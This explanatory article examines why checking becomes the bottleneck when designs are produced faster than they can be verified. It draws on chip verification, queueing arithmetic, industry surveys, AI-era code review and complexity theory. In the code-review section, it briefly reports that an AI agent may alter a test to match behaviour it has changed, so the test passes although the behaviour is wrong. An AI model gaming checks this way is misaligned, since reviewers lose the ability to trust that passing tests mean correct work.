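# Verification bottlenecks when designs are generated faster than they can be checked

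## How a chip is designed and checked

Verification means checking a design against its specification, the statement of what it must do. It becomes a bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process, when designs are produced faster than anyone can check them. This can happen in most kinds of engineering, but digital chips are a particularly clear case. A large processor has billions of transistors, a factory takes months to make the first copies, and nobody can rewire a chip that a customer already owns. Chip firms have therefore developed a long series of checks to find mistakes before manufacture.

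An adder, a circuit that adds two binary numbers, is small enough to follow through the whole series. Every processor contains at least one.

### From specification to code

The specification of a 64-bit adder fits in a sentence: given two binary numbers of 64 digits each, output their sum. Drechsler (2020), in *PolyAdd*, puts the requirement more exactly in two equations, which hold at every digit position *i*:

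cᵢ = aᵢbᵢ + aᵢcᵢ₋₁ + bᵢcᵢ₋₁

sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits of the two inputs, sᵢ is the digit of the sum, and cᵢ is the carry into the next position. Two symbols side by side mean AND, the plus sign means OR, and ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. So a position carries a 1 when at least two of its three incoming digits are 1. This is ordinary column addition in base two.

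The equations specify what the adder must compute, but not how. The simplest circuit, a ripple-carry adder, is a row of 64 one-digit cells, each of which passes its carry to the next. It uses few gates but is slow, because the last cell cannot finish until all the others have. A carry-lookahead adder computes, for whole groups of positions, whether each group will produce a carry by itself or only pass one along. Its delay grows with the logarithm of the number of digits, but the circuit is more complicated.

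Engineers first describe the adder in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out a digital chip's behaviour clock cycle by clock cycle. The clock is a signal that ticks at a fixed rate. At each tick, the chip's registers, which are small memories, store new values, and the logic between them has until the next tick to compute the values they will store then. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes SystemVerilog as the dominant language for RTL. In SystemVerilog, the adder itself can take a single line, in effect *s = a + b*.

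The main check on RTL is simulation. A program runs the code on an ordinary computer, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model, a trusted implementation of the same function. For the adder, the reference model could be the computer's own addition. Engineers write some tests by hand for awkward cases, such as adding 1 to a number made entirely of ones, where the carry has to travel through all 64 positions. For the rest, they define which inputs are legal and have the computer generate millions of random cases that meet the definition. Wong and colleagues report that running all the tests for a complex chip once can use thousands of processor-core hours.

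Much of that cost comes from the slowness of simulation. Abraham (2020), in *Design Verification*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, gives 20 to 1,000 clock cycles a second for a microprocessor simulated from its RTL. A real processor with a 3 GHz clock gets through three billion cycles a second, so even at the top of that range one second of its working life takes about 35 days to simulate. Emulation is much faster. Engineers load the design onto a large array of reprogrammable chips, which then behave like the chip under development and run at around 50 MHz. The same second now takes a minute, and programmers can start the Linux operating system on a processor that does not exist yet. (The gain varies: Wong and colleagues put it at about a thousandfold, which implies a quicker simulator than Abraham's.)

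Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a design has a stated property, and a successful proof covers every input the model allows. However, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as the dominant method, because proof tools run out of capacity on large designs. In practice, teams prove critical properties of selected blocks and simulate the whole chip.

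At some point the team has to stop testing and freeze the RTL. Abraham lists the criteria that Motorola used around 2001: 40 billion random cycles without a bug, every planned test done, coverage targets met, a falling rate of new bugs, and a certain calendar date reached. Coverage measures how much of the design, or of a list of situations, the tests have exercised. Forty billion cycles is only 40 seconds of operation for a chip with a 1 GHz clock.

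### From gates to a finished chip

Synthesis software then translates the RTL into logic gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR. As *How a chip is designed* explains, besides the RTL the software needs a library that represents the production technology and a file of constraints that set out what to optimise for. It first produces a generic network of gates, then maps the gates onto standard cells, which are ready-made layouts from the library. The choice between adder circuits is usually made at this stage. A ripple-carry adder saves space if the clock leaves time to spare, but a faster clock may rule it out.

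Synthesis software has bugs, so engineers run an equivalence check, a formal method that proves the gates compute the same function as the RTL. They repeat it after later changes to the gates. Johnson (2012), in lecture notes at Indiana University, points out that one description often serves both as an implementation of the level above and as a specification for the level below. The RTL is checked against the written specification, the gates against the RTL, and the layout against the gates. This keeps each comparison manageable, but a mistake at the top is carried into every level below. If the designer wrote a minus sign instead of a plus sign in the RTL, the equivalence check will pass because the gates also subtract.

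The next step is layout, in which software places every cell on the chip and draws the metal wires between them. This gives the adder physical properties that its code did not have. Timing analysis adds up the gate and wire delays along each path between registers. At 5 GHz, a signal has 0.2 nanoseconds to travel each path, and the slowest path in a ripple-carry adder runs through the whole chain of carries. If the signal arrives late, the next register can store a wrong value even though the logic is correct. Engineers repeat the analysis for chips manufactured slower or faster than intended, for higher and lower supply voltages, and for the product's operating temperatures, which for a car range from −40°C to 125°C.

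Other checks concern the drawing itself. The factory sets rules for such things as the width of wires and the gaps between them, and Wong and colleagues report that the rule manual for an advanced process can exceed 1,000 pages. Another program works out what circuit the drawn shapes form and compares it with the intended gates, in case two wires touch that should not. A failure in any of these checks can send engineers back to the layout or even to the RTL. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that such loops cause weeks of delay on large designs.

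Sign-off is the decision by a responsible person or body that the evidence is enough to proceed. The firm then releases the finished layout for manufacture, a step called tape-out, after which any change is slow and costly. The first chips come back roughly two to four months later.

Engineers test these chips for both manufacturing faults and design bugs. A manufacturing fault, such as a broken wire in one copy's adder, affects only that copy, so test equipment applies a stored set of input patterns to every chip that leaves the production line. To find design bugs, which are present in every copy, engineers mount the first chips on test boards, run real software on them and trace any misbehaviour to its cause. Firms also run chips hot to remove the ones that would fail early, typically for 72 to 168 hours and for up to 1,000 hours when the chips are for cars or aircraft.

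### Verification and validation

Nearly every check before tape-out compares one description of the chip with another. Validation, by contrast, checks that the specification or the finished product meets the need it should serve.

Suppose a firm wants to sell a processor that runs programs written for Intel's x86 chips. Its engineers use the documented instruction set as their specification, and their design passes verification because it carries out every instruction as documented. But some existing programs rely on undocumented behavior of Intel's chips, and those programs crash on the new processor. The design fails validation, because the customers wanted a chip that runs their software. Abraham regards this as the real difficulty in making an x86-compatible chip. One remedy in the lecture is to record the instructions that an existing x86 machine executes while running an application,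 and to use the recording as a test.

Comparing the design with its specification more thoroughly would not have helped here. *Formal Verification for Hardware Security* (Yan, 2025) therefore distinguishes bugs where the implementation departs from the specification, bugs in the specification itself, and specifications too vague to show whether the design is wrong. Engineers in industry use the terms "verification" and "validation" less strictly. They call most work on the first manufactured chips "post-silicon validation", although much of it checks the chip against its specification and is strictly verification.

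### Why nobody tests every case

For a tiny adder, complete testing is easy. Two numbers of two digits each have four digits between them, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, and Johnson's notes treat verification as the equivalent of running all 16. But each extra digit on both numbers multiplies the count by four. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and at a billion tests a second these would take nearly 600 years. For the 64-bit adder:

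2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ input pairs

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10⁹ per second = 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds ≈ 10²² years

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A million machines working side by side would still need 10¹⁶ years.

Random sampling does better than these numbers suggest, because many mistakes make a large share of the results wrong. A handful of tests will probably reveal two swapped wires, for example. But random tests can easily miss faults that appear only in rare cases. For a carry to start in the first position and run through all the others, both first digits must be 1 (a chance of one in four) and the two digits must differ in each of the remaining 63 positions (one in two each time). The chance for a random pair is 2⁻⁶⁵, so at a billion random tests a second, this case would turn up about once in 1,200 years. It therefore needs a hand-written test, which an engineer can write only after thinking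 of the case.

The adder is also one of the simplest kinds of block, because its output depends only on its current inputs. Most of a chip has memory, so its behaviour also depends on what happened earlier. Abraham notes that a system with 300 storage elements has more possible states than the universe has protons, and just five 64-bit registers hold 320 bits. A bug may appear only in one of those states and with one particular input, and a test can reach that state only through the right sequence of earlier inputs.

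Formal proof avoids the problem for some adders. Drechsler proved that the work needed for a complete formal check of three types of adder, including ripple-carry and carry-lookahead, grows only polynomially with the number of digits. No such guarantee is available for circuits in general.

### What a late error costs

A factory prints a chip layer by layer, and each layer needs its own mask, a kind of stencil that carries part of the design. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price of a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for older processes (90 to 45 nanometres), more than $1 million at 28 nm, more than $10 million at 7 nm and close to $40 million at 3 nm. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites an estimate of over $30 million for 2 nm. These figures are rough. A firm may have to pay again if the chip does not work.

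A respin is a new manufacturing run of a chip to correct faults found in the previous one. Its severity depends on where the fault lies. The transistors sit at the bottom of the chip with the metal wiring above, and designers scatter spare cells among the working ones. A repair may therefore only require rerouting some wires, which lets the firm keep most of its masks. A change to the logic usually requires a full new set of masks and another round of verification. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new consumer desktop PC chip reportedly delayed well into 2026*, Anton Shilov writes that a respin of a 4 nm processor typically takes three to six months. Small changes to the upper metal layers can take only weeks, and deeper ones can take more than half a year.

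Some faults do not need a respin because the firm can work around them in microcode or firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. But an update cannot change the chip's physical circuits, such as the gates of an adder. The Register (2011) reports that Intel took a $500 million charge in the 1990s over a flaw in the Pentium's floating-point arithmetic, and that an error in a lookaside buffer, a small memory for address translation, delayed AMD's quad-core Barcelona processor by six months.

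A chip can also fail when its logic is correct. At the end of January 2011 Intel stopped shipping a support chip, code-named Cougar Point, because some of its disk-drive connections could degrade over time. Affected computers had been shipping for about three weeks. Intel expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements and to lose $300 million of revenue that quarter, and it did not expect full-volume supply until April. The chip had passed rigorous functional testing by Intel and by computer makers, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel has late metal fix for design error*. Intel's change notice, which TechPowerUp reproduced, describes the fix as a minor change to a metal layer to reduce wear, with no change to functionality.

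A software team can usually send out a bug fix within days, at almost no cost per copy, so it often makes sense to release early and let users find some of the faults. Teams that write software for aircraft or pacemakers can't work this way, and they check more. Chip firms also have much less room to release early, which is why Krishna and colleagues consider functional verification even more important for chips than for software. If a mask set costs $30 million, a check that lowers the chance of a full respin by one percentage point saves an average of $300,000 in masks, not counting the months lost to a respin.

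## When checking limits the whole project

A chip firm with tens of millions of dollars at stake in a mask set has good reason to check its designs thoroughly. This makes checking valuable, and usually expensive, but not necessarily a bottleneck. Whether a step is a bottleneck depends on its capacity, the amount of work it can finish in a given time.

### Bottlenecks and expensive steps

Suppose a firm's designers can write six blocks of RTL a month, its verification engineers can check four, and its layout engineers can handle ten. The firm completes four blocks a month, because checking is the bottleneck. If the designers double their pace, the firm still completes four, and the backlog of unchecked blocks grows by eight a month instead of two. At the designers' original pace, adding verification engineers would increase output until they could check six blocks a month. After that, designing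 would be the bottleneck.

A step is a bottleneck if giving it a little more capacity would make the whole process deliver more. An expensive step can have capacity to spare. Chip manufacturing is very expensive and takes months, but a factory works on many chips at once. If it has room for every design that a small firm sends, a bigger factory would not get that firm any more chips. An engineer who must sign off on every change may cost the firm very little and still hold up everybody else. Most published figures on chip verification measure time, money or staff, so they are only indirect evidence of a bottleneck.

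### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic works for projects. If a step takes up a share *p* of the project's time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project needs six months of designing followed by six months of checking, making the designing ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 6.6 (0.6 + 6), which is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant designing would only double the speed. After the tenfold speedup, checking takes up 91% of the schedule, so nearly all further gains have to come from there. Halving the checking time as well would cut the project to 3.6 months.

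This calculation assumes that checking starts when designing ends, and that a design made faster needs no more checking. Neither is quite true of chips. Verification engineers start simulating finished blocks while designers are still writing others. They also spend more time on debugging than on anything else, according to Siemens' *Part 8*, an instalment of its report on a 2022 industry survey. A tool that repaired RTL quickly would shorten some of that work too. But a faster designer may make more mistakes. If the extra faults lengthened the checking from six months to nine, the project would take 9.6 months, so designing ten times faster would make the whole project only 1.25 times faster.

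Amdahl's law concerns the time that one project takes. A firm that runs projects back to back gains even less from faster design, because its designers can start the next chip while the verification engineers check the last one. If each step takes six months, the firm completes a chip every six months, and making the designers ten times faster would not change that rate.

### Queues

Software teams meet the same problem in smaller pieces. When a developer finishes a change to the code, a colleague usually has to approve it, and new changes arrive all week. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the case where changes arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the team takes the changes one at a time in order. The mean time from submission to approval is:

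mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

For a team that can review 10 changes a week, this gives:

| Arrivals per week | Mean time per change | Mean number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a week, the workload grows by less than a fifth, but the mean time quadruples because random arrivals come in bunches. At 8 arrivals a week the team can do two extra reviews a week to clear a bunch, while at 9.5 it can do only one extra every two weeks. At 12 the backlog grows by two changes a week and passes 100 within a year.

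Real teams have several reviewers, who can hurry or work late, so the exact numbers will differ. But the steep rise near full capacity is common to queues with irregular arrivals, so reviews can slow down badly even while the team has slightly more capacity than work. For the same reason, small improvements help a lot. At 9.5 arrivals a week, raising capacity from 10 reviews a week to 11 cuts the mean time from two weeks to about five days.

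Faulty work also uses up review capacity, because each corrected version must be reviewed again. If reviewers return one change in five, and corrected versions are returned at the same rate, then 8 new changes a week require 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 reviews. The team is then at its limit, even though its developers are producing no more than before.

### The design gap of the 1990s

The chip industry has already had one famous bottleneck scare, about design rather than checking. In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip firms, warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by about 40% a year and design productivity by only about 20%. At those rates the gap would grow by a factor of 4.7 in ten years, and factories could soon make far bigger chips than anyone had time to design. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) compared design productivity with chip complexity, which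 was growing by about 60% a year, and that gap would grow almost eighteenfold in a decade. Spencer and Seitz expected design costs, team sizes and project lengths to become major barriers by the end of the century.

Foster (2013) writes in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* that the industry never felt the gap's effects. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* attributes this to steady improvement in design software and a market in ready-made blocks, which let firms reuse designs instead of starting afresh.

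The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009), a joint industry forecast, has the fullest figures. A designer could complete about 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 600,000 in 2007, or 150 times as many. Reuse of small, large and then very large blocks accounts for a factor of about 18, and better software and working methods account for the remaining factor of 8. ITRS puts average growth between 1990 and 2009 at 39.6% a year, although the figures in its table work out to nearer 35%. Both rates are far above the 20% in the warning.

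By the same estimate, the hardware design of a typical chip for a portable device cost $15.7 million in 2009 and would have cost around $1.8 billion without the innovations since 1993. Nobody would have paid that much, so the design bottleneck would have led firms to build simpler chips. The productivity figures are also rough. A Japanese industry group put 1999 productivity at 6 to 12 times the roadmap's figure.

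SEMATECH mistakenly treated the growth of design capacity as fixed. Firms saw the shortage coming and invested in removing it, and the same could happen with verification. Foster argues that it will be harder this time because verification effort grows at a double exponential rate, so the remedies that closed the design gap will not be enough.

Reuse saves some checking because the supplier has already tested the block. But the supplier can't test how the block will behave alongside others it has never seen. In Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussion *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, Andy Nightingale of the chip-component firm Arteris describes customers who unpack each purchased block, run its tests and see them all pass, then connect the blocks and find a fault nobody anticipated. In 2009, the ITRS roadmap was already reporting that late bugs often involved such interactions. Verification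 engineers outnumbered designers by as much as two to one on the most complex projects, and the roadmap called verification a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions".

The double exponential is less convincing. The number of states a chip can be in does grow that fast, because it doubles with every added storage element and the number of elements itself grows exponentially. The effort that firms report has grown substantially, but far more slowly than that, because no team tries to visit every state. According to Siemens, demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022, to about two and a half times its starting level, while demand for designers grew by 2.7% a year.

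### The Wilson surveys

Most of these staffing figures come from one industry survey, run every two years by Siemens, which sells verification software, and the Wilson Research Group, a market research firm. The latest survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on FPGAs, which customers can reprogram after manufacture. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts verification at roughly half of project time and describes most projects as behind schedule. The survey's figure for first-silicon success, the share of chips good enough for production at their first manufacture, drew attention. In the announcement, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, the firm's chief scientist for verification, gives it as 5%, down from 14.4% two years earlier.

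The rate of first-time silicon success had stayed near 30% for about twenty years. Siemens recorded 24% in 2022, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* covers the drop in 2024.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | How Siemens found participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | about 30% | about two-thirds | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | industry lists |
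| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | most | sample provider |

The last column matters because Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Until 2022 it used industry lists, including the members of its own training site, and then it switched to a commercial provider of survey participants. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after the switch as equivalent. Some of the fall from 24% to 14.4% may therefore come from asking different people. The fall from 14.4% to 5% doesn't have this problem, although many participants in 2024 skipped certain questions.

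The 5% figure represents 16 of 320 people. If the sample were random, the true figure would probably lie between 3% and 7%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. But the sample isn't random, and in 2026 it included an especially large number of people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result, since a verification crisis helps it sell verification tools. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* notes that Siemens commissioned the 2024 survey. The closest thing to an outside check is a survey by Synopsys, a competitor with the same interest. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that its results looked "not quite as bad", though the trend was the same.

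He also questioned what the number measures. A firm may respin a working chip because it uses too much power or runs too slowly to sell, and Schirrmeister thinks buyers have become more demanding about both. He told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins from the start. This can be sensible if a firm can afford the masks, because a real chip runs millions of times faster than a simulation of its RTL, which makes the first manufacture a very good test. For such a firm, a respin is part of the checking and doesn't mean that the checking failed.

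Siemens says explicitly that the survey does not establish causes. Foster's preferred explanation is that chips now fail through interactions between hardware, firmware, power management and security, which different teams check separately. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), he also blamed newcomers, such as carmakers and cloud firms that design their own chips without decades of experience.

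Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, gives the explanation closest to a bottleneck. He told Semiconductor Engineering that firms which used to produce one chip every 18 months now want four or five a year, and that none of them is hiring to match. In terms of the queue described earlier, arrivals have multiplied while capacity has barely changed. This is one executive's impression, but Mohan Dhene of the chip firm Alphawave Semi independently described the same trend, with a smaller increase of two to three times.

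### Half of the time or 80% of the effort

Verification's share of project time has changed little in two decades. It averaged 49% in 2007 and 56% in both 2010 and 2012, according to Siemens' *Part 5*, on the 2012 survey, and was about half in 2026. Other estimates are much higher. Chen and colleagues write in their report on the US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop that verification may take 80% of design effort.

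Part of the difference is folklore. In the same instalment Foster complains that almost every paper on verification opens by putting it at 70% of a project's effort, a figure for which he could find no credible source. He avoided asking participants about effort directly, because he expected them to repeat it. (In 2025 he wrote himself that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs in verification", which is advice rather than a measurement.)

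But time and effort are also different quantities, and the two figures can both be right. In the 2022 survey the average project had about one verification engineer for every designer, and Siemens found that designers spent 49% of their own working time on verification. If verification engineers do nothing else, the share of all their hours that goes to checking is:

(1 + 0.49) ÷ 2 ≈ 75%

The share is 83% with two verification engineers per designer and 92% with five, a ratio Siemens says is not unusual for processors. This rough estimate leaves out layout and software staff and assumes that the ratio at the project's peak holds throughout. Still, it shows how a project can spend half its calendar time and 80% of its design effort on checking.

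Amdahl's law can be applied to calendar time or to working hours, depending on which the firm wants to save. If checking takes half the calendar time, designing ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times faster. If checking takes 80% of the working hours, the same improvement cuts total hours by a factor of only 1.2.

Chen and colleagues expect AI to raise verification's share of the effort further because it can generate designs quickly. Faster design raises that share even if the amount of checking stays the same. In the 12-month project above, checking went from 50% to 91% of the schedule with no extra tests. The total amount of checking would grow only if AI also produced more designs or worse ones. The workshop took place in December 2024, and the claim rests on reasoning rather than on measured projects.

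Slow checking can also hold up the AI while it designs. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, reviewed more than 275 papers on generative AI in computing, from software down to chip layout, and found a fast generator and a slow evaluator nearly everywhere. Tools that write RTL run a simulator again and again to find and repair their own mistakes. For some processor designs, a single measurement of one candidate takes a detailed simulation of every clock cycle. "The common bottleneck is not generation", they conclude. A tool that writes RTL ten times faster may therefore not finish a working design ten times faster, even before the verification team sees it. (Most verification teams now use AI themselves, though only 9% of participants in the 2026 survey called it broadly integrated into their work.)

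### Code review since AI tools

None of these chip figures isolates the effect of faster design. That effect is easier to study in software, because AI tools have raised the rate at which developers submit code, and the systems that store the code record every review. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers look for faults and often also ask whether the change is a good idea, so code review is part verification and part validation.

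The best evidence comes from a software company with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. The paper estimates AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

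Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company's output reached roughly twice its old rate in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The added pull requests were also larger, and each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests as before. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the effects as an upper bound for the industry.

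*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 survey responses received in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and only 9% of the people emailed responded. Reviewers complained about the number and size of pull requests, pressure to be productive, and developers who took too little care with the code they submitted. When asked how their work had changed, 71% said they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem.

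That second task is slow because AI-written code often arrives without an explanation. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that an AI agent's reasoning usually disappears once the code is finished. The reviewer then has to work out why the code looks as it does, which a human author could have explained.

A team can review fewer changes when they are larger or harder to check. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells products in this market. Pull requests were 51% larger on average in teams that had moved to heavy AI use. If review time grows in proportion to size, a team that could review 10 changes a week can now review 6.6. If the team still received eight changes a week, which used to get through review in half a week each, its backlog would grow indefinitely.

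### How an overloaded check gives way

In practice no backlog grows forever. When more work arrives than a team can check, authors wait longer, reviewers look less closely, or changes go out without any review.

The Faros data contain the largest reported increase in waiting. Median review duration rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its former length, while average review time only about doubled. An average can rise less than a median if the slowest reviews were already very slow, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the larger figure. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports only small differences in merge time between the pull requests of AI agents and those of people, some of them in the agents' favour. This is weaker evidence against a bottleneck than it looks, because if agents' and people's changes wait for the same reviewers, a surge in AI-written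 code delays both, and comparing them will not reveal the delay. Merge times also exclude pull requests that were never merged.

Queues also form in chip projects, where they show up as missed deadlines. The share of projects behind schedule rose from 66% to 75% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, though the same caution about the change in participants applies.

Weaker checks are harder to see because the records still show a review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers increasingly approved pull requests without commenting, and within months of the announcement automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. The company still merged twice as many changes per engineer, so in the strict sense review did not limit its output. Reviewers raised their capacity by giving each change less attention, but the queue formula treats capacity as fixed. A manager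 who counts only merged pull requests would see a success and no bottleneck.

It is unclear whether the lighter review did any harm. The rates at which developers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught many of them. It may also be too early to tell, since the share of AI-written code rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026. Faros, by contrast, reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled. The academic study deserves more weight because its authors had nothing to sell, but it covers only one company. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and reviewers having less difficulty keeping up.

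A chip team can weaken its checks in a similar way by running fewer tests than it had planned. Motorola's criteria for freezing a design, for example, included a calendar date. According to ITRS, industry teams checked only a few aspects of each design because time and money were tight.

Some changes go out with no review at all. Faros reports that such merges rose by 31.3%, though Osmani's account doesn't give the starting level. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives more detail on public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed, 8% to 14% of people's changes skipped review, depending on the type of change. For AI agents, the figure was 25% for bug fixes, 41% for reorganised code and 69% for tests. Projects seem to be choosing which changes to review. The agents' overall rate fell over the period while the human rate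 held steady, so a rising volume of AI-written code need not raise the share of code that goes unreviewed.

However, tests are a questionable choice of what to leave unread. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent that has altered a program's behaviour may then alter the test to match, and the test will pass even if the new behaviour is wrong.

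A few firms have gone further and made it their policy to release code without review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM that people must not review the code. By contrast, the guidelines of the Linux distribution Debian require human review of every change.

Chip firms can rarely adopt such a policy, but FPGA teams come closer because they can load a corrected design after manufacture. According to Siemens, these teams have traditionally moved to the laboratory as early as possible and debugged there. Siemens also reports that 83% of FPGA projects in the 2020 survey had at least one serious bug that reached production. By 2026, such escapes had become more common.

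## Whether checking is easier than producing

If checking a design takes a tenth of the time that making it does, one reviewer can keep up with ten designers. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as trying a key in a lock is easier than cutting one, but others are far harder to check than many people expect. The theory of computation explains part of the difference.

### A puzzle that is quick to check

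Four switches, A, B, C and D, can each be on or off. The puzzle is to find a setting that meets all six of these rules:

1. A is on, or B is off, or C is on.
2. A is off, or B is off.
3. B is on, or C is off, or D is off.
4. B is on, or C is on.
5. A is on, or D is on.
6. B is off, or C is off.

Suppose four on/off switches, A to D, must be set to meet every rule in a list, and a setting meets a rule if at least one part of the rule is true. If someone proposes A on, B off, C on, D off, reading the list once is enough to confirm that it works. Finding that setting takes longer, because there are 16 settings and no other one works. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 300 switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but checking one proposed setting still means reading the rules once.

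This is a small case of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Theorists call the problem 3-SAT when no rule has more than three parts. SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given any evidence.

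The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. This problem, 3-SAT and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Fortnow and most of his colleagues believe the answer is no.

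None of this shows that checking is easy in general. By definition, problems in NP have answers that are quick to check, but a design task may or may not have this property.

### One bug, or none at all

A bug in a circuit can be much harder to find than to confirm. Anyone who has an input that produces the wrong output can confirm the bug with one test. For example, random tests almost never trigger the longest carry in a 64-bit adder, but an engineer who knows which two numbers to add can test it immediately.

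Correctness is a claim about every input, so no single test can prove it. The same difficulty arises if the puzzle gets a seventh rule, "C is off, or D is on". Now no setting works, and no single setting can prove that. One could try all 16 settings, or argue as follows. If B were on, rule 2 would force A off, rule 1 would then force C on, and rule 6 would forbid that. So B is off, which forces C on by rule 4 and D off by rule 3, and the seventh rule fails. This argument is short, but nobody knows whether every unsolvable puzzle has a short one, or how to find one in every case.

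The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has evidence that is quick to check. "Are these two circuits equivalent?" is one of them, because a single input on which the outputs differ proves that they are not. It is also co-NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest questions in the class. Any puzzle that asks for switch positions satisfying a set of rules can be turned into a circuit that takes the positions as inputs and outputs 1 if they meet all the rules and 0 otherwise. This circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check equivalence would also be a fast way to identify unsolvable puzzles. The problem is hard even for very shallow circuits. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that deciding whether a circuit with only two layers of AND and OR gates is "not equivalent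 to false" is NP-complete.

Circuits that only add and multiply numbers are much easier to compare. Each computes a polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at only a small share of points. If they have degree 100 and each input is chosen at random from a trillion values, the chance that they agree on one test is at most one in ten billion. A few random tests will therefore almost certainly reveal any difference. Random testing gives no such guarantee for circuits made of AND and OR gates, because two of them can differ on exactly one input out of 2¹²⁸.

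Chip firms nevertheless run equivalence checks routinely. "Co-NP-complete" describes the worst case, and the gates that synthesis software produces are far from it. Because those gates are derived from the RTL, many signals inside the two descriptions match, and the tool can prove the descriptions equivalent piece by piece. For much of this work, the tool encodes the question "can these two outputs ever differ?" as a very large Boolean formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy it.

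Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the position of a switch and follows the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. In the six-rule puzzle, a solver that starts with B on soon reaches a contradiction and adds the rule "B is off". The positions of the remaining three switches then follow without another guess. Vanhove explains in *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning* (2024) that industrial problems tend to have structure that makes them solvable in practice, even though no efficient method may exist for SAT in general. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that engineers used to take NP-completeness as a reason to give up on a problem and now take it as a reason to try other approaches.

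### Why no program can check every program

A circuit without memory has a finite number of possible inputs, so exhaustive testing would eventually show whether it is correct. Software can be harder to test, because a program may run forever, and however long a tester waits, a program that is still running might be about to finish.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will halt. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists.

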